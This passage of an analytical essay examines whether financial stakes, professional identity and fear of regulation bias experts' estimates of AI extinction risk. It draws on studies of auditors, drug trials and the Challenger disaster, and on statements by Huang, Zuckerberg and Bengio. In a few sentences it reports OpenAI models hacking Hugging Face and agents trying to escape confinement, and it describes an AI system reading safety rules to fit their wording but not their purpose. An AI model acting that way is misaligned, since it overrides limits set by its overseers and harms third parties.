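Students have no professional reputation to lose and no training in impartiality, so perhaps experts would do better. Trial lawyers provide some evidence, because their predictions about their own cases can eventually be checked against the outcomes. In a survey described by Chao and colleagues, 481 American litigators named a minimum goal for a pending case and estimated the probability of achieving it. The median estimate was 70%, and 56% of the lawyers achieved their goal. The gap could reflect bias in favour of their own clients or ordinary overconfidence. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody randomly assigned the lawyers to clients or asked what they would have predicted for the other side.

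Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study in which teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania listed the districts they thought comparable with their own. Each side tended to pick districts whose salaries supported its case. These were experienced negotiators with money at stake, but Autor points out that their answers may have been strategic. A union official who privately thinks a poorly paid district is a fair comparison has good reason not to say so on a questionnaire.

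Auditors are a better test, because the law requires them to be impartial about the companies that pay them. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined being hired by the company under audit, and the other half imagined being hired by a firm that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules, although no client actually paid anyone in either group.

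In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman asked people to value a company that was up for sale, with some playing auditors for the buyer and some for the seller. Participants gave a public valuation and then a private one, and were rewarded if the private one was accurate. The private valuations leaned towards the client too. By the tests set out earlier, this looks like motivated reasoning rather than lying, since a liar would have dropped the bias when rewarded for accuracy. An experimenter could also ask AI researchers for a private estimate, but has no way to reward them for its accuracy.

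Perhaps the closest parallel to the AI case is an experiment that Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues reported in 2013. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score how dangerous the same offenders were, and deceived them about which side was paying. Experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had, a pattern noted in *More Than a Feelin'*, a law-journal article on settling lawsuits. The difference was larger on the scale that left more to personal judgement, which gives some experimental support to Thompson's rule about discretion.

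Somebody could run almost the same experiment on AI researchers. The researchers would review an unfamiliar company's report on the safety of a new model, some believing that the company had commissioned the review and others that a regulator had. If the two groups' scores differed, this would be evidence of bias among AI researchers, not just among auditors and psychologists. It would not show how much that bias contributes to anyone's p(doom), because researchers already have opinions about extinction before the experiment and no experimenter can randomly assign their careers.

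### Warnings, incentives and disclosure

Babcock and Loewenstein told some students in the lawsuit experiment that stakes can bias even people who mean to be honest, and found no effect on predictions or settlements. These students expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Spamann also found that a simple intervention did not remove the law students' bias.

Paying for accuracy didn't reduce the bias much either. Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for a correct answer from 5 to 50 euros at the online tournaments. The bias in factual beliefs didn't change. The bias in confidence may have fallen from about 9 points to 5, but the difference could have been due to chance. By comparing debaters with adjudicators, they calculated that the bias cost a debater about 2 euros in expected winnings with the 50-euro prize, which is perhaps too little to notice.

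Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did reduce the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the accident case to 98 business students and asked half of the pairs to do this before predicting the judge's award. Among the other pairs, the motorcyclist's side predicted $21,783 more than the driver's side. Among the pairs who listed weaknesses, the difference was $4,676, which was not statistically significant. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

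This is a large improvement for a few minutes' work, but besides asking for a list, the instructions told students that judges often rule less favourably than each side expects, so some may have adjusted their predictions to fit what the experimenters seemed to want. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because a plain warning had failed before and the students later behaved differently in a negotiation that counted towards their grades. AI researchers could easily copy the exercise. Before stating an estimate, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would write out the best reasons to think that too low, and someone who puts it at 50% the best reasons to think that too high. We don't know whether this would bring their estimates closer, because the students had 27 pages of shared facts in which to look for weaknesses, and AI researchers would first have to agree on which facts to include.

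Institutions usually rely on disclosure instead. Scientific journals ask authors to list their payments, and people who comment on AI are often expected to mention their shares, so that readers can allow for the bias. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) with jars of coins. Some students guessed how much money was in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who had examined it closely. In one version the advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. In two others they earned more when the guess was high, and in one of these the guessers knew about that incentive.

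The results are easiest to read side by side:

| What the advisers were paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

With disclosure, the advisers exaggerated by a further $4. The guessers discounted the advice by only a further $2.67, so their guesses were higher than those of guessers who got no disclosure. Cain and his colleagues suggested that the advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, and may have felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

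The advisers in this experiment were anonymous students with no reputation to protect, so a scientist with a public reputation might behave better. But disclosure also had an advantage here that it lacks in the AI dispute, because it told the guessers which way the advice was likely to be wrong. Learning that an expert owns shares in an AI company doesn't reveal the direction of any bias, since shares can pull an estimate either way.

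### Toxicologists and drug trials

In some professions, people with the same training work for employers with different interests, so researchers can compare their judgements without an experiment. For *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and the general public. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than toxicologists in universities and government did. All were experts in the same subject and answered the same questions, so ignorance of toxicology can't explain the difference.

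Influences other than salary can also explain why industry and academic toxicologists differ. Chemical companies may attract toxicologists who already think that people worry too much about chemicals. Industry scientists may also know more about how little of a substance reaches customers, while academics may see more of the research on animals given huge doses. The survey recorded each person's opinion only once, after they had taken their job, so it can't separate these explanations from the influence of a salary. Surveys of AI experts have the same limitation, and AI experts also agree less than toxicologists do about what counts as harm.

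The evidence is firmer in medicine, because thousands of trials test whether treatments work and some have commercial sponsors. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on industry sponsorship in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a drug or device worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

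On the usual checklist for trial quality, the sponsored trials did about as well as the others on most points and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives the real treatment. Any bias must therefore come from something the checklist doesn't cover. A sponsor can compare its drug with a weak rival or a poor dose of a good one, or leave a disappointing result unpublished. Sponsored papers also drew conclusions that matched their own results less well. None of this requires a scientist to fake data, and it differs from the tobacco and fossil-fuel campaigns, in which companies set out to create doubt. A more charitable explanation is that manufacturers pay for large trials mostly when earlier work suggests that a drug will succeed, in which case some of the excess of favourable results is deserved.

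AI companies test their own models before release and publish the results, much as drug companies do. Outside evaluators could repeat those tests and count how often the company judged its model safer than they did. This might reveal a bias in how companies assess particular dangers, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. The same comparison couldn't be made for extinction risk, because there is no equivalent test to repeat.

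### The Space Shuttle

The managers and engineers of NASA's Space Shuttle, unlike toxicologists and drug companies, estimated the probability of a single kind of disaster, and later flights tested their estimates. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the break-up of the shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven in January 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management.

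That is a thousandfold disagreement within one organisation, about as wide as the gap between LeCun's estimate and the bottom of Hinton's range. Feynman pointed out that at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer who reviewed the record of earlier rockets counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. The managers argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman wasn't sure whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

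The shuttle flew 110 more times after Challenger, and on one of those flights, in 2003, Columbia was lost with its crew. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the probability of exactly one loss in 110 flights is about 37%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the probability is about 0.1%. The later record is therefore more than 300 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on the managers', even without counting Challenger. NASA also redesigned the boosters after 1986, which should have brought the risk closer to the managers' figure. Years of survival can't distinguish between estimates of extinction risk nearly as clearly.

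Unlike the risk in the AI dispute, the shuttle's risk could be measured by counting failures over a hundred flights. That count still doesn't settle why the managers were wrong. Feynman suggested that they may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep the money coming, or that they may have sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their own engineers. The engineers' jobs also depended on the shuttle, so a simple theory of financial interest would have predicted low figures from them too. The two groups may have disagreed because the engineers dealt with the cracked turbine blades while the managers dealt with the budget.

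### What the mortgage bankers did with their own houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled millions of home loans into securities and sold them as safe. When house prices fell, many people concluded that the bankers had known all along. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at what 400 managers who worked with such securities had done with their own homes. A manager who privately expected a crash would have sold, moved somewhere smaller or at least put off buying a second house. The study compared the managers with 400 lawyers and with 400 financial analysts who followed companies unconnected with housing.

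On average, the managers didn't sell before the fall or become more cautious between 2004 and 2006, and some groups of them bought more aggressively than the comparison groups did. Most of them evidently believed in the market they were selling, since they put their own families' money into it. This fits badly with the theory that they lied to their customers. It fits well with both motivated reasoning and an honest mistake, because house purchases don't show how the managers came to believe what they did.

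The test worked because property records are public and because anyone who foresaw the crash could profit from it. A banker who sold his house in 2006 could buy it back for less in 2009, but a researcher who correctly predicts human extinction would not survive to profit from it. She may stop paying into a pension, but people neglect their pensions for many reasons, and a colleague who thinks the risk is 50% might keep paying into his because he could still have a long retirement.

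## The accusation that commercial stakes lower estimates

A coin toss was enough to shift the judgement of students who had to argue a case, so a fortune in shares could plausibly shift an executive's. But a plausible suspicion is not yet a reason to distrust his estimate. In full, the commercial accusation has three premises:

1. The expert or the expert's employer gains if people believe the risk is small.
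2. Gains of this kind tend to bend what people think or what they say.
3. The reasons the expert offers are too weak to support the low estimate alone.

The conclusion is that the estimate deserves less weight than an outsider would otherwise give it.

The accusation needs all three premises because an outsider can accept an expert's estimate either for its argument or on trust. Suppose a bridge company's engineer says a new bridge will hold. If she hands over calculations and they are correct, nobody needs to know who pays her. If she gives no calculations, her salary matters only if the company profits from a reassuring answer and such profits tend to distort engineers' judgment. If either condition fails, her salary is no reason to trust her less than any other engineer.

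People usually ask about an expert's motives because they can't judge the technical case. But the argument that commercial stakes lower an expert's estimate works only for someone who has judged the expert's reasons and found them weak, so it is least useful to the people who most want it. Journalists often point out the financial gain without assessing the reasons. When Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained about pessimism in January 2026, Gizmodo answered that AI was the technology "that's supercharged his fortune". That is true, but the argument also requires showing that his reasons are weak.

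### From tobacco to AI

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, made the accusation at greater length. He wrote that AI developers who admitted their product could be unsafe might lose their careers, reputation, funding, prestige, stock options and future opportunities. He added that they might also fear that a small concession would lead to a moratorium like the one on human cloning. He called their conflict of interest "unquestionable" and wrote that it "would be flagged by any ethics panel". By Thompson's definition he is right, but an ethics panel flags a person's circumstances, even if the person's estimate is perfectly accurate.

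Yampolskiy used tobacco and oil companies to show that conflicts of interest distort what people say. Tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". He also quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair, who said it was "difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends" on not understanding it. These accusations differ because the oil companies in his example were lying, while Sinclair's man really doesn't understand. Internal documents could therefore expose only the companies.

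Yampolskiy was milder about individuals than these comparisons suggest. He called self-described sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings", and conflict of interest was only the last of six explanations he gave for their views. The others were that they knew little about AI, knew AI but not AI safety, were sceptics by profession, hadn't read the literature, or had heard only weak versions of the arguments. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) wrote that they "cannot in good faith comment" on whether any sceptic's argument has an ulterior motive.

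Yampolskiy offers some evidence about AI researchers themselves, though it is thin. After a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its writers out of concern for AI research and its funding. Yampolskiy didn't name the researchers, and they may also have thought the paper was wrong. Still, it's an example of people in the field judging a warning by how it might hurt their own interests.

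In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio described catastrophe as an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. He wrote that many arguments for speeding up AI come from very rich individuals and corporate lobbies with a financial interest in short-term profit.

Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, ten times the company's gain. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $5 billion, so it can still expect to profit from the release.

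The company in this example could know that the risk is 1% and go ahead anyway, so an externality explains reckless conduct better than it explains a low estimate. Bengio connected the incentive to low estimates when he wrote that future risks are so uncertain that developers can easily convince themselves they will solve the safety problem. A company that knew the true figure would also have a reason to hide it from regulators. However, extinction differs from an oil spill because it would kill the shareholders too. Their deaths would be only a tiny share of the total harm, but most people care about their own survival.

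Yampolskiy used a distinction from Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, between intellectual scepticism, which is meant to find the truth, and politicised scepticism, which is meant to serve some other purpose. One statement can have both purposes, and a politicised statement can be correct.

The usual model for politicised scepticism is the tobacco strategy. In the 1950s, as evidence linked smoking to cancer, cigarette companies began telling officials and the public, rather than scientists, that the science was unsettled and that governments therefore shouldn't regulate. Other industries, and people who opposed regulation on principle, later did the same with acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. Doubt was enough to delay new rules, so they didn't have to prove that anything was safe.

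In 2018, sceptics of superintelligence (AI much cleverer than any human) ran no advertising campaigns and argued largely in journals. One of them, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, apologised after publishing a quotation that compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. By 2026 the dispute had become much more political. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, reports that President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", and that Huang told policymakers not to let science fiction drive their decisions. But Huang speaks in his own name, and it is well known that his company sells AI chips.

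The comparison with tobacco is unfair to AI companies in one respect. Tobacco companies denied a danger that researchers had measured, but no AI company has a measurement of the probability of extinction, so none can "know better" in the same sense. Yampolskiy also defined scepticism as doubt about the consensus of the AI safety community, many of whose members presumably joined because they were already worried. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among lung specialists, who didn't enter medicine because they opposed smoking. He conceded that the evidence about superintelligent systems is weaker than the evidence about existing ones, because nobody can test superintelligent systems before they exist.

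Comparing AI companies with tobacco companies understates the conflict of interest in one respect. Doctors independent of the tobacco industry could study smoking, but many of the people best able to judge the dangers of AI work for the companies that build it.

A company can also shape the debate without affecting any scientist's judgement. Suppose 90 scientists put the risk at 10% and ten sincerely put it at 0.1%, for an average of about 9%. A company then pays for the ten to travel and speak until the public hears from them as often as from the other 90. The average estimate the public hears falls to about 5%, although no scientist has changed their mind or said anything they don't believe. This is no reason to distrust the ten, since the public is misled only about how many experts agree with them.

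### Jensen Huang

Few people have more to lose than Huang if governments slow AI down. His company, Nvidia, makes the chips that run much of the world's advanced AI. In September 2026 it was worth roughly $5 trillion and had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*. If a slowdown cut its sales by a tenth, Nvidia would lose nearly $10 billion in revenue a quarter.

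Jensen Huang's language grew stronger during the year. In January, on the No Priors podcast, he complained about respected people who "painted a doomer narrative", but he thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely, as Slashdot noted. In July, he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). In September, Hong (2026) quoted him in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* as giving a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030.

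Huang's 0% estimate covers only about four years. Someone could consistently give extinction no chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2050. The opening of Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* omits the year, which makes the claim much broader. But Huang set no deadline when he spoke of "complete nonsense" in July, so he probably thinks the long-term risk is very low too.

He has given several reasons:

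- He doesn't see researchers "having any reasonable ability to create god AI", according to Insider Gaming's *Nvidia CEO Says AI “Doomer Narrative” Is “Hurtful” To The Industry*. By this he means a system with a supreme command of human language, genomes, proteins and physics alike.
- He considers safety an engineering problem and expects AI to become safer as it advances, as cars did.
- He wants governments to regulate actual harms and to apply existing laws before writing new ones.
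- He thinks frightening people does damage of its own. In Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, his example is a country that scares graduates away from software engineering and then runs short of engineers.

Only the first two bear on the probability of extinction. The others concern what governments should do and what people should say, and a warning that discourages graduates can still be true. Huang also supports guard rails, has called safety "paramount", and says companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

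Nvidia's commercial interest is more complicated than the accusation assumes. Hong points out that a full-speed AI race sells chips, but a shift towards defending against rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would sell them too. At the end of September Nvidia launched a platform that confines such agents and shuts them down if they try to escape. It said the product could have stopped OpenAI's models from hacking the AI company Hugging Face that summer. A customer who thought AI was harmless wouldn't need this platform, and a government that thought AI would kill everyone might ban the chips. Nvidia therefore does best if people believe that agents can misbehave and that engineers can stop them, which is roughly what Huang tells them. Critics may find that message suspiciously convenient, but an engineer who sincerely believed it would build the same product.

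Huang replied in a CBS News interview that Nvidia's success depends on the safe deployment of AI, and that its value would suffer otherwise. This is a good answer about ordinary failures, which could lose him customers. It is less reassuring about a disaster that comes without warning, because the share price would fall too late to make anyone more careful.

He makes a similar accusation against his opponents. He said on the podcast that chief executives who ask for regulation are "deeply conflicted" and "advocating for themselves". In September he said that their warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he didn't know what the motives were. He inferred a motive because he found their arguments weak, without first showing that anyone gained. If executives who speak about AI policy are advocating for themselves, the accusation also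 applies to him, since he is one of them.

### Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun

In 2018, when Facebook was under attack for spreading fake news, one observer suggested that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted people to think of software as friendly because fear of computers would hurt his business. By 2026 the complaint was about competition. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to keep his company "from being stymied in catching up to competitors". A company that is behind has an obvious reason to oppose a slowdown, since everyone might have to stop where they are.

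Zuckerberg gave his reasons in a post on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He argued that any laboratory that neglects safety will fall behind, because customers won't use agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems do. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait. According to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, Zuckerberg also supported independent evaluators and said Meta would devote most of its computing power to products instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

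Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down* reports that Zuckerberg had previously argued that a policy delaying American models "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk. That is a little hard to reconcile with Meta's own delay of several months. He could reply that one company's delay doesn't stop the other American companies, while a government policy would delay all of them.

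None of these statements contains a risk estimate, so a critic who accuses Zuckerberg of a low estimate has to guess what his estimate is. He might think extinction is very unlikely, or he might put the chance at 5% and expect a coordinated slowdown to make things worse by helping China.

LeCun's estimate is public and extremely low, but as an employee at Meta he had much less to gain than Zuckerberg. His reasons are also more technical. Like the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he doubts that today's neural networks are evidence that uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent. Bengio, who has debated him many times, calls him a friend with very different views on some of these issues. LeCun has kept his view since leaving Meta, though he now has his own AI company to protect.

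### Developers who gain and still warn

Several owners of AI companies don't give the lowest risk estimates, though they would be expected to if commercial stakes reliably lowered estimates. Amodei gave his 25% estimate while running Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed his September 2026 call for a slower pace, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. Similarly, of 45 projects to build general AI that researchers had surveyed by 2018, only two dismissed concerns about the risk.

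The figure of two in 45 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a project that never mentioned the subject would presumably not have counted as dismissive. A company's scientists and its lobbyists can also say different things. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed that burning fossil fuels was warming the planet while its publicity campaigns expressed doubt. A survey of its laboratories would have found little denial and would not have shown what the company was telling the public.

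This reply doesn't work for Amodei, who both runs his company and issues its warnings. A critic could keep the accusation by arguing that a company's interest depends on its place in the race. A slowdown helps the leaders if it preserves their lead, and it hurts companies that are behind or that sell equipment to everyone. This fits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which favoured slowing down or stronger safeguards, and Meta and Nvidia, which opposed a coordinated slowdown. It doesn't fit Musk, whose company xAI was also trying to catch up. Amazon, which sells computing power and said there was no need to choose between progress and safety, could count for or against this explanation.

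Five out of seven is fairly good, but the critic would have chosen the theory after seeing the results. The theory also predicts who wants a slowdown, not who thinks extinction is likely. To apply it to the estimates, the critic would need to check the first premise for each company, because someone who works in AI doesn't necessarily gain from a low number.

### How much distortion the accusation needs

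Even if Huang and LeCun gain from low estimates, correcting LeCun's 0.01% for a bias as large as the student debaters' would raise it only to about 0.014%, which wouldn't change anyone's plans. Huang's 0% would still be 0%, however large the correction. A bias as small as the debaters' could explain such low estimates only if it built up over a career.

A company that is willing to mislead can state any number it likes, because it doesn't have to believe the number itself. If Huang's 0% were a strategic misstatement, no adjustment could recover his real opinion, and it would be sensible to ignore the number. But accusing him of this requires evidence that he privately believes something else, and the size of Nvidia's revenue isn't evidence of that.

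### Whether the reasons are too weak

The third premise gets the least attention, although the other two don't discredit a soundly argued estimate. Bengio does address it, writing that many arguments for not worrying are really "intuitions of people who feel certain that there is no danger", with no convincing chain of reasoning.

Two years before Zuckerberg made his argument from the market, Bengio raised an objection that applies to it. Companies may well prefer safe AI, but safety and profit sometimes conflict, and a company can also fail at safety while trying sincerely. Bengio imagines an AI system with a main goal and a written set of safety rules. If the system can reach the goal without breaking the rules on any reading of them, there is no problem. If it can't easily do both, it will tend to find a reading that fits the rules' wording but not their purpose, much as clever lawyers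 do with tax law.

Customers will punish failures of this kind if they notice and survive them. They have less reason to punish harm to others. Hugging Face, for example, was the victim of that summer's hack, not a customer whose agent had disobeyed. Liability helps deter such harm because victims can sue, but no court could award damages for extinction. Zuckerberg's argument therefore fairly supports expecting reliable products but gives little reason to expect a low risk of extinction. He was making the narrower point that laboratories can slow down by themselves when they need to.

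Huang's technical argument does bear on the probability. If he were 95% sure that nobody will build "god AI" by 2030, and thought that building it would carry a 5% chance of extinction, the risk would be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. To get below 0.01% without changing his view of how dangerous such a system would be, he would have to be at least 99.8% sure that nobody will build one. Bengio gives a reason to doubt that anyone can be so certain. Before ChatGPT, he says, most AI researchers, himself included, expected its abilities to be decades away. A reader can see, without knowing what Huang does for a living, that his argument could support a low estimate for 2030 but not an estimate of zero.

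There are two objections to judging Huang this way. First, he may have better reasons that he didn't have time to give in a television interview. Second, the standard must apply to everyone. Bengio asks for "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. That is sensible advice for a government deciding whether to take precautions, but it doesn't make 10% a better estimate than 0.1%. Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses, including his own side's, so if a low estimate should be discounted because the reasons given for it are weak, many high ones should be too.

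### Sceptics without shares

Many people who doubt the danger earn nothing from AI companies. In 2018 most of the prominent sceptics of superintelligence had no apparent ties to industry. In 2026 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, like LeCun and Marcus, doubted that uncontrollable superintelligence was imminent.

The existence of skeptics with no stake in a chipmaker, such as Mitchell, doesn't show that Huang's estimate is unbiased, since money may lower some estimates while other causes lower the rest. But someone who distrusts Huang can judge Mitchell's case without having to correct for such a stake. If her case is good, low estimates have support that doesn't depend on trusting him. Her case may support a less extreme estimate than his, however, because someone can doubt that superintelligence is imminent and still think it dangerous in the long run.

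Independent sceptics are also useful to companies, which can quote them without paying them. That is no reason to think the sceptics dishonest, and it doesn't explain why they hold their opinions. Owning shares can't explain the opinions of sceptics who have none, but those sceptics may still have their own reputation or their field's to protect.

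## The accusation that professional identity and dislike of regulation lower estimates

A scientist who owns no shares in AI companies can still lose a great deal if the public decides that AI might kill everyone. Critics who say so usually run three claims together:

- Accepting the danger would hurt a researcher's belief that her work has done good.
- Talk of the danger would damage the field's reputation, and its funding with it.
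- Worried politicians would take over decisions that researchers now make for themselves.

A threat to a researcher's sense of having done good could lead her, through motivated reasoning, to a low estimate that she sincerely believes. Worry about grants or regulators could also make her keep quiet about a danger she privately believes in.

### Bengio's account of his own mind

The best evidence about identity comes from Bengio, who thinks it affected him. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he tried to explain why he had taken so long to worry. He began his research in 1986, and for most of his career he did not think about misuse because his results seemed so far from human abilities. Then he read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of the leading AI textbook,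 about keeping control of superhuman machines. Bengio followed the argument but had "not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

He also had reasons, which he says are still common among AI researchers. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening, and he expected society to enjoy large benefits long before any danger arrived. He thought future machines would probably work differently from current ones, so designing safety measures for them seemed hard.

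When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than critical. ChatGPT had mastered language, which he hadn't expected, and it could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 reasoned better still, although OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and training. Bengio had spent over two years on a method for giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, and he began to see how little might be missing from these systems. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

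He wrote that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that this self-image gives them the energy to continue. Thinking that they may have contributed to something hugely destructive is painful, so human nature, he argued, leads them towards "brushing aside these thoughts" or finding comfort in reassuring arguments. He admitted that on some days he wished he could do the same.

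### What a confession can establish

New evidence explains much of Bengio's change of mind. Suppose that before ChatGPT he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. His risk estimate for the period would have been 2%. If he then raised the chance of arrival to 90% and kept the chance of catastrophe at 20%, his estimate would rise ninefold, to 18%, without any change in his honesty or courage. These figures are illustrative, and he published no such estimates.

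His new timeline doesn't explain why Russell's book had so little effect on him in 2019, since Russell's argument didn't require superhuman AI to be close. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the book, Russell compares the problem to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody knows how long the work will take. A researcher who expected human-level AI in forty years could still have concluded that work should start now.

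However, Bengio describes a lack of attention in those years, which isn't quite the same as a low estimate. He seems never to have examined his view closely, because doing so would have been unpleasant. If other researchers do the same, their estimates are out of date rather than distorted, and may change quickly when something forces them to examine the question.

Bengio's confession may also be mistaken, because people can't observe what causes their beliefs. Someone who has recently changed his mind may remember his old view as a failure of nerve because that makes the new one look braver. A colleague who still puts the risk near zero would report no inner struggle whether he had suppressed his fears or never had any. Bengio's essay is evidence that the mechanism feels real to one thoughtful person, but it doesn't show how many others are affected.

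Bengio's change of mind in 2023 is also some evidence against a strong form of the accusation. He had invested even more of his life in neural networks by then than he had in 2019, but he still changed his mind within months. Hinton, who left Google that spring, had invested even longer. If identity holds estimates down, then for some people it does so only until the evidence becomes strong, as we would expect from Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

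Bengio warns people on both sides of the debate, including himself, about self-serving bias, and doesn't treat his own experience as proof that his colleagues are biased. He thinks that being certain of doom is as unscientific as ridiculing the risk. His public reputation now rests partly on his warnings, so he also has a stake in high risk estimates.

AI could also hurt researchers' pride by outperforming them. Yampolskiy quotes Baum's suggestion that a technology able to outperform humans threatens people's sense of self-worth, and that some may therefore reject information about it even if it is true. This seems plausible for people who have built their lives on being clever. But it applies just as much to novelists and chess players, so it gives no particular reason to distrust computer scientists.

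### The memory of AI winters

Early AI researchers made grand predictions that soon proved wrong, and in 1973 a critical review, the Lighthill report, led the British Science Research Council to sharply cut its support for the field. Another slump followed in the late 1980s. Researchers call these periods AI winters, and some feared a new one as late as 2008. Most researchers turned to narrow problems they could solve, and many came to regard talk of superintelligence as the kind of boasting that had got them into trouble.

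Baum worries that this memory gives academics a reason to dismiss superintelligence to protect the field's reputation and funding. Something similar happened in nanotechnology, where people working on useful materials had to share the name with people predicting molecular machines. But the AI winters also gave researchers an honest reason for doubt, because superintelligence had turned out to be much harder to build than the pioneers expected. A researcher who has been sceptical since 1988 might be so for either reason, or both.

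Someone who fears another AI winter also has a different motive from the one critics usually suspect. He plays down superintelligence because it may fail to arrive and leave investors angry. His low risk estimate comes from his doubts about the technology, so he needn't be hiding a danger he believes in.

This motive had already weakened by 2018, since AI was producing real results and its researchers could easily find jobs. In 2026 it explains very little about a young engineer with several job offers. It could still affect older researchers, who may have kept the cautious habits they formed when grants were scarce.

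More direct evidence of concern about money comes from people who asked others to say less about the risk. Yampolskiy lists "Keep it Quiet" among the objections to AI safety work. According to this objection, public discussion of the risk might cost the field its funding, bring in regulators and start another AI winter. The senior researchers who complained about a paper on malevolent AI had the same worry about funding, and they could have had it even if they believed everything in the paper.

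In 2009 a panel set up by the main American association of AI researchers reviewed fears about losing control of intelligent machines. Its members were sceptical overall, according to Yampolskiy, and they recommended outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and about the promise of AI. This recommendation doesn't show that the panel was protecting the profession's image, as a critic might suspect, because a panel that sincerely thought the public's fears were unfounded would have recommended the same thing.

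### Russell on denial and the fear of a ban

Russell has made the fullest case that AI researchers are in denial. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he says a threat to their lifelong vocation can make intelligent and thoughtful people say things they would later want to take back. He collects examples from well-known AI researchers, whom he declines to name. One argued that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Another argued that horses are stronger than us and nobody demands proof that they are safe.

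His most striking case is the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project, which called a race of superhuman robots probably impossible. Russell compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known cancer would never be cured. He suspects two motives. One is the wish to be rid of the uncomfortable question of whether humans could keep control of machines cleverer than themselves. The other is tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against what sounds like an attack. In the article, he mentions only tribalism and calls it the main reason.

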